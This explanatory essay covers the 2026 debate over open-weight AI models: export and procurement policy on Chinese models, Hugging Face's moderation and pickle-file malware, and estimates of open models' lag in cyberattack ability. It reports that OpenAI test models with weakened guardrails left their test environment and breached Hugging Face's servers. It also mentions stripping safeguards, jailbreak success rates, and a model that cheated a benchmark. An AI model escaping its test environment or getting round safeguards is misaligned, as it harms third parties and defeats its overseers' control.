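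In his view, a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would address neither of his main worries. He worries most that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. It could do this with an unpublished model. He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights make such attacks harder to prevent, but the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

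Amodei would instead keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and act against large-scale distillation. He would also require all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo safety testing before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. He spoke well of industry proposals that exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thinks testing would have to be global, because an untested foreign model could do as much harm as an American one. He hopes China would take part, since biological weapons threaten it too.

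He agrees with much of the July letter. He wrote that open weights give more people access to the AI economy, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He also agrees that governments should deal with distillation through targeted legal and commercial measures. But he rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in each case, and wants tests to settle both questions.

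The same test would restrict open models more than closed ones. If a closed model proves dangerous, its developer can add filters and sell it only to approved customers. The developer of an open model has to make the model itself safer or keep the weights private. Amodei's rule could therefore amount to a ban on the most capable open models, even though he doesn't ask for one. Brookings warns that American rules which penalise open models would favour closed ones at home and let other countries lead in open models. As a partial answer, Amodei hopes that new training methods, including some that Anthropic has studied with the research company AE Studio, will make open models safer.

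Anthropic sells closed models that compete with free ones. On the open side, Hugging Face hosts open models, Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and companies such as Replit build products on them. Forlini (2026) examines the interests of the open side in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*.

### Chinese models and distillation

Other critics object mainly to who makes the models. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had spent seven months examining Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

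The committees fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. Congress received a warning about Huawei in 2012, but American carriers kept buying its cheap equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think models could be harder to remove, because companies adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without saying where they came from.

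The comparison is limited because a company that has downloaded a Chinese model can go on using it whatever Beijing decides. But the company becomes dependent if it needs the next version. The committees note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. They also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

The committees make a separate complaint about distillation. They say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. This may be a reason to punish those developers, but it is not an argument against open weights in general, because a company can distil a model and keep the result private.

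The committees' security argument applies more directly to openness. In September 2026, they write, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The developer rated it comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees add that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to remove its safeguards. They also cite breaches at several South Korean banks that autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The breaches would be evidence of marginal risk only if the DeepSeek model gave the attacker something that other tools could not.

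Brookings had argued in August that calls for restrictions offered "little to no supporting evidence" of a threat to national security. The House report makes that harder to maintain, at least for cyberattacks. But Brookings' objection to a ban doesn't depend on that claim. It compares a ban with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It blames those tariffs for higher prices and less innovation at home while Chinese makers won markets elsewhere.

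### What Washington decided

When the Commerce Department's NTIA advised the government in 2024 to monitor open weights rather than restrict them, it was judging much weaker models.

The strictest American measure of 2026 applied to closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality. Fable was in use again by July. Such an order would achieve little against a model whose weights were already public.

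The debate over a ban grew in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models. Officials also considered limiting government purchases, issuing cybersecurity warnings and adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). American companies generally need a licence to supply technology to listed firms, and the article says a listing would also effectively block unlicensed access to the laboratories' own technology.

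On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its plan for testing advanced models before release. Participation would be voluntary, and the plan would exempt open-weight models, three unnamed people told POLITICO. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) notes that open models did not yet match the best American ones. That is a reasonable ground for testing closed models first, but a permanent exemption would be hard to defend, because testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw.

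The White House seems to have reached a similar view. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, said open models might face review later if their abilities jumped. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* then cited a WIRED report that the White House planned to include open models once they matched Mythos's hacking ability. If the House committees are right about Z.ai's model, the Chinese developer has already reached roughly that level, and a voluntary American programme gives it little reason to submit its models.

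Congress has concentrated on government purchases. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to prohibit models from ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, along with derivatives of those models. Neither was law by 15 October, when *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no general ban and no new Entity List action over distillation.

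The Senate's wording covers models made by fine-tuning, merging, quantisation or distillation, so a defence contractor would have to know every model that a given model was derived from. This matters for the Hub because Alibaba's Qwen is the usual starting point for new models there, and the information about what a model was derived from comes from labels that uploaders write themselves.

The House committees also did not recommend a general ban. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), their twelve recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, recording which models a product contains, and building an American open-weight alternative. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to *Trade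 group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

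## What the evidence shows on the disputed points

Some disagreements over open weights are about facts, so evidence can narrow them. Supporters and critics disagree about how much a host such as Hugging Face can limit harm from what it distributes, whether open weights help defenders or attackers more, and how soon open models gain the dangerous abilities of closed ones.

### Can a host limit harm from what it distributes?

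Hugging Face's content policy bans malware, harassment, and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, among other things. Any user can report a repository. The company can then ask the owner to change or gate it, or can itself make it less prominent, block access to it or delete it. A model is harder to judge than a picture or a post because the harm usually comes later, when someone else uses it. Hugging Face therefore considers where a model came from, how its developer handles it and what people have used it for.

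An early test of this approach came in June 2022, when Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, uploaded GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI, on about three and a half years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is known for racist and antisemitic abuse. The model learned to write convincing posts of the same kind. Kilcher then had bots use it to post on the board about 15,000 times in one day, without telling the people there.

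Hugging Face first left the model available for download but switched off the box on its page where visitors could try it. Delangue criticised the 4chan experiment but thought researchers could learn from comparing the model with others. Days later, after more criticism, the company blocked downloads too. By then users had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, and copies stayed available on other sites. Switching off the box was least effective against the people most likely to misuse the model, since anyone who can operate thousands of bots can also download and run a model.

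Removing a model from Hugging Face does not affect copies that users have already downloaded, which run without contacting the company. It also does not affect derivative models, which the company has to find and judge separately.

In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that the Hub held more than 5,000 models for generating images of real people without their consent. Many depicted female celebrities, and people had used such models to make pornography. Most were small add-on files that teach an image generator to draw one person's face. Another site, Civitai, had banned models of real people that May under pressure from payment companies, but its users organised to copy them to the Hub, so the ban moved many of the models instead of removing them. Hugging Face's policy plainly covers pornographic images made without consent. It is less clear about a file that can produce both those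 images and ordinary portraits, though the company's criteria let it consider how people use the file.

Some uploads harm the person who downloads them. PyTorch long stored weights in pickle, the Python programming language's general format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and an instruction can make Python run a named function. Some objects can't be rebuilt any other way, but whoever made the file chooses the function. Opening a model can therefore start a program that steals passwords, even if the user never runs the model. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on the Hub that contained malicious code, including one that gave a stranger remote control of the computer that loaded it.

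Hugging Face's answer was a simpler format called safetensors. The file begins with a short table that gives the name, dimensions and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers. The loading software copies the numbers into memory and has no instruction for running a function. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the format in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code. However, safetensors protects only the weights. Some models come with their own Python programs, and a user who agrees to run one has to trust its author.

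The Hub still accepts pickle files and scans them, mainly by looking for functions on a list of dangerous ones. An attacker can use a function that isn't on the list, or make the scanner misread the file. In February 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, described two models whose makers had deliberately damaged the pickle files partway through. The scanner could not read the files properly, but Python ran the malicious instructions at the start before reaching the damage. Hugging Face removed both models within a day and improved the scanner. Scans of this kind cannot detect a model trained to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase, because the model's weights are ordinary numbers.

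Criminals also use the Hub as a respectable place to store files. In January 2026 the antivirus company Bitdefender reported that a fake Android security app was fetching malware from a dataset repository on the Hub. The attackers uploaded a slightly different version about every 15 minutes so that scanners would not recognise it, making more than 6,000 changes in about a month. Hugging Face deleted the repository when Bitdefender reported it, but the operation reappeared under another name.

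The company also stores the passwords and access keys that its users' Spaces use to reach other services. In May 2024 it disclosed that someone might have obtained some of them. It cancelled many of the keys and advised users to replace theirs.

These cases fit Bengio and colleagues' view that deleting a model hinders casual users more than determined ones. A safer file format has done more against malicious code than any scanner could. The effect of Hugging Face's removals depends on how many people download a harmful model before the site removes it and how often the model reappears elsewhere. Regular figures on both would make that effect much clearer.

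### Do open weights help defenders or attackers more?

The intrusion of July 2026 also began with a malicious upload. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a dataset exploited two flaws in the company's dataset-processing system to run code on one of its machines. The intruder collected credentials there, spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend, and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and its published software was clean. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, the company was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data.

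Later findings made the breach look more serious. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the intruder ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's own AI monitoring had detected the attack. Staff then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what had happened. They first sent it to leading closed models through commercial APIs, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. With its help, they reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual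 days. Running the model themselves also meant they did not have to send the stolen credentials to another company.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' guardrails to test their hacking ability, and they left the test environment to look for the answers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* quotes the company calling the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026).

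The two companies drew different lessons. OpenAI argued that models this capable could help security teams find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. It later admitted missing early signs, including an alert on 27 June that its staff decided did not justify stopping the test. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

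Delangue said the incident proved that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and that every defender needed broad access to AI. The incident supports his point about access. Closed developers could meet part of that need by approving investigators in advance, but the investigators would still have to send their evidence to another company.

GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face's defenders partly because it did not refuse their requests, but it would not have refused an attacker's either. SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, found that the model refused none of the cyberattack and dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

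Its successor, GLM-5.3, is a stronger test of the argument. Simple techniques got Anthropic's researchers past the model's guardrails between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, conclude that the model makes malicious people significantly more capable, though they accept that it can also help defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but it has also shown that delaying a wider release can help defenders. It gave selected defenders early access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

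Researchers at Epoch AI, an American group that studies trends in AI, tested GLM-5.3's ability to attack web browsers. Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix in their code before users receive the update, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM-5.3 did this for all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to visit a prepared web page for the attacker to be able to steal files. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most two days, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including setup and testing. They also spent about $100,000 on Google's Chrome without producing a successful attack.

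The same experiment helped defenders. The attacks on the latest versions also needed an unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models favour attack or defence overall.

Critics had predicted severe consequences if a model like Mythos Preview became widely available. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, argued in the autumn that GLM-5.3 had reached that level and been public for more than a month with little visible change. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his view that such models speed up an existing problem, but admitted he was nervous. The disclosures are hard to interpret because a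 defender may have found a published vulnerability first.

The July investigation shows that open weights can help a defender, but one case can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, and neither can a laboratory attack on Firefox. A fair comparison would need records of real breaches, including which model the attacker used and whether the attacker could have managed without it, and a count of the flaws that defenders fixed using similar models. Delangue has proposed a legal duty to disclose attacks by AI agents, which would supply some of this evidence, though criminals are unlikely to comply.

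### How long after closed models do open ones gain dangerous abilities?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time, by looking up when a closed model first matched an open model's test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that by this method, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Hugging Face's own estimate of the gap is two to five months.

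Mozilla estimates that the best open models lag the best closed ones by about 4.4 months. It compared the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the work would take a person. The best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. Closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, and at that rate a 1.74-fold increase takes about 4.4 months. Open models' task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but a few months of results from a handful of models are a weak basis for such a forecast.

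These figures describe general ability, and the lag in hacking ability can differ. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open-weight models lag by four months in general ability as of May 2026. For cybersecurity, the group's October estimate is six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, AISI had found a lag of four to seven months, shorter than the lag of six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

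Open models do not always lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in overall ability, though. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability, but one from February 2026 in hacking.

Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models in general use, but CAISI and AISI jointly tested its hacking ability in July and found it far weaker. Its overall score was 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The evaluation included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build a complete attack from a known flaw (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber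 Capabilities*, 2026).

A developer can also affect the gap by choosing what to train on. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to publish the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81 per cent of tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained on the unfiltered data. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement on this test.

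One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, can be used to check these estimates directly. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines, which a model must take over by completing 32 steps in sequence. This would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody defends the network during the attack, so it is easier to take over than a well-protected real one. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the test. If open-weight models lag by six to seven months, as Epoch estimates, the first of them should complete it in October or November 2026.

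No open-weight model was publicly known to have done so by early December. AISI reported in July that GLM-5.2 had kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. GLM-5.3 has come closer on a different test, in which the security company Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attacks to carry out in simulated networks. It completed three of them at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, adds that Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

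Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview suggests a shorter lag, of less than five months, but building an attack on one program is a different skill from working through a whole network. Test scores may also overstate how well the model would do on unfamiliar code. When Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws planted in open-source code, the model relied partly on code memorised from training in about 80 per cent of the successful attempts examined.

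The missing result on The Last Ones could mean that the lag in this skill is longer than Epoch's estimate, or only that nobody has published a test of the newest open models. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that in December two of OpenAI's closed models beat the hardest network AISI had built. If Epoch's estimate holds, defenders would have until June or July 2027 before open models could do the same. AISI has cautioned that its own July estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in the spring.

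There is less evidence on biology, where defenders may need far longer than a few months to prepare. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and hacking tasks.

For now, three to seven months is a reasonable range for most of the abilities these tests measure, and the latest estimate for hacking is at the longer end. AISI could narrow that range by testing GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on The Last Ones, with the same computing budget it gave Mythos Preview, and publishing the results even if both models fail.
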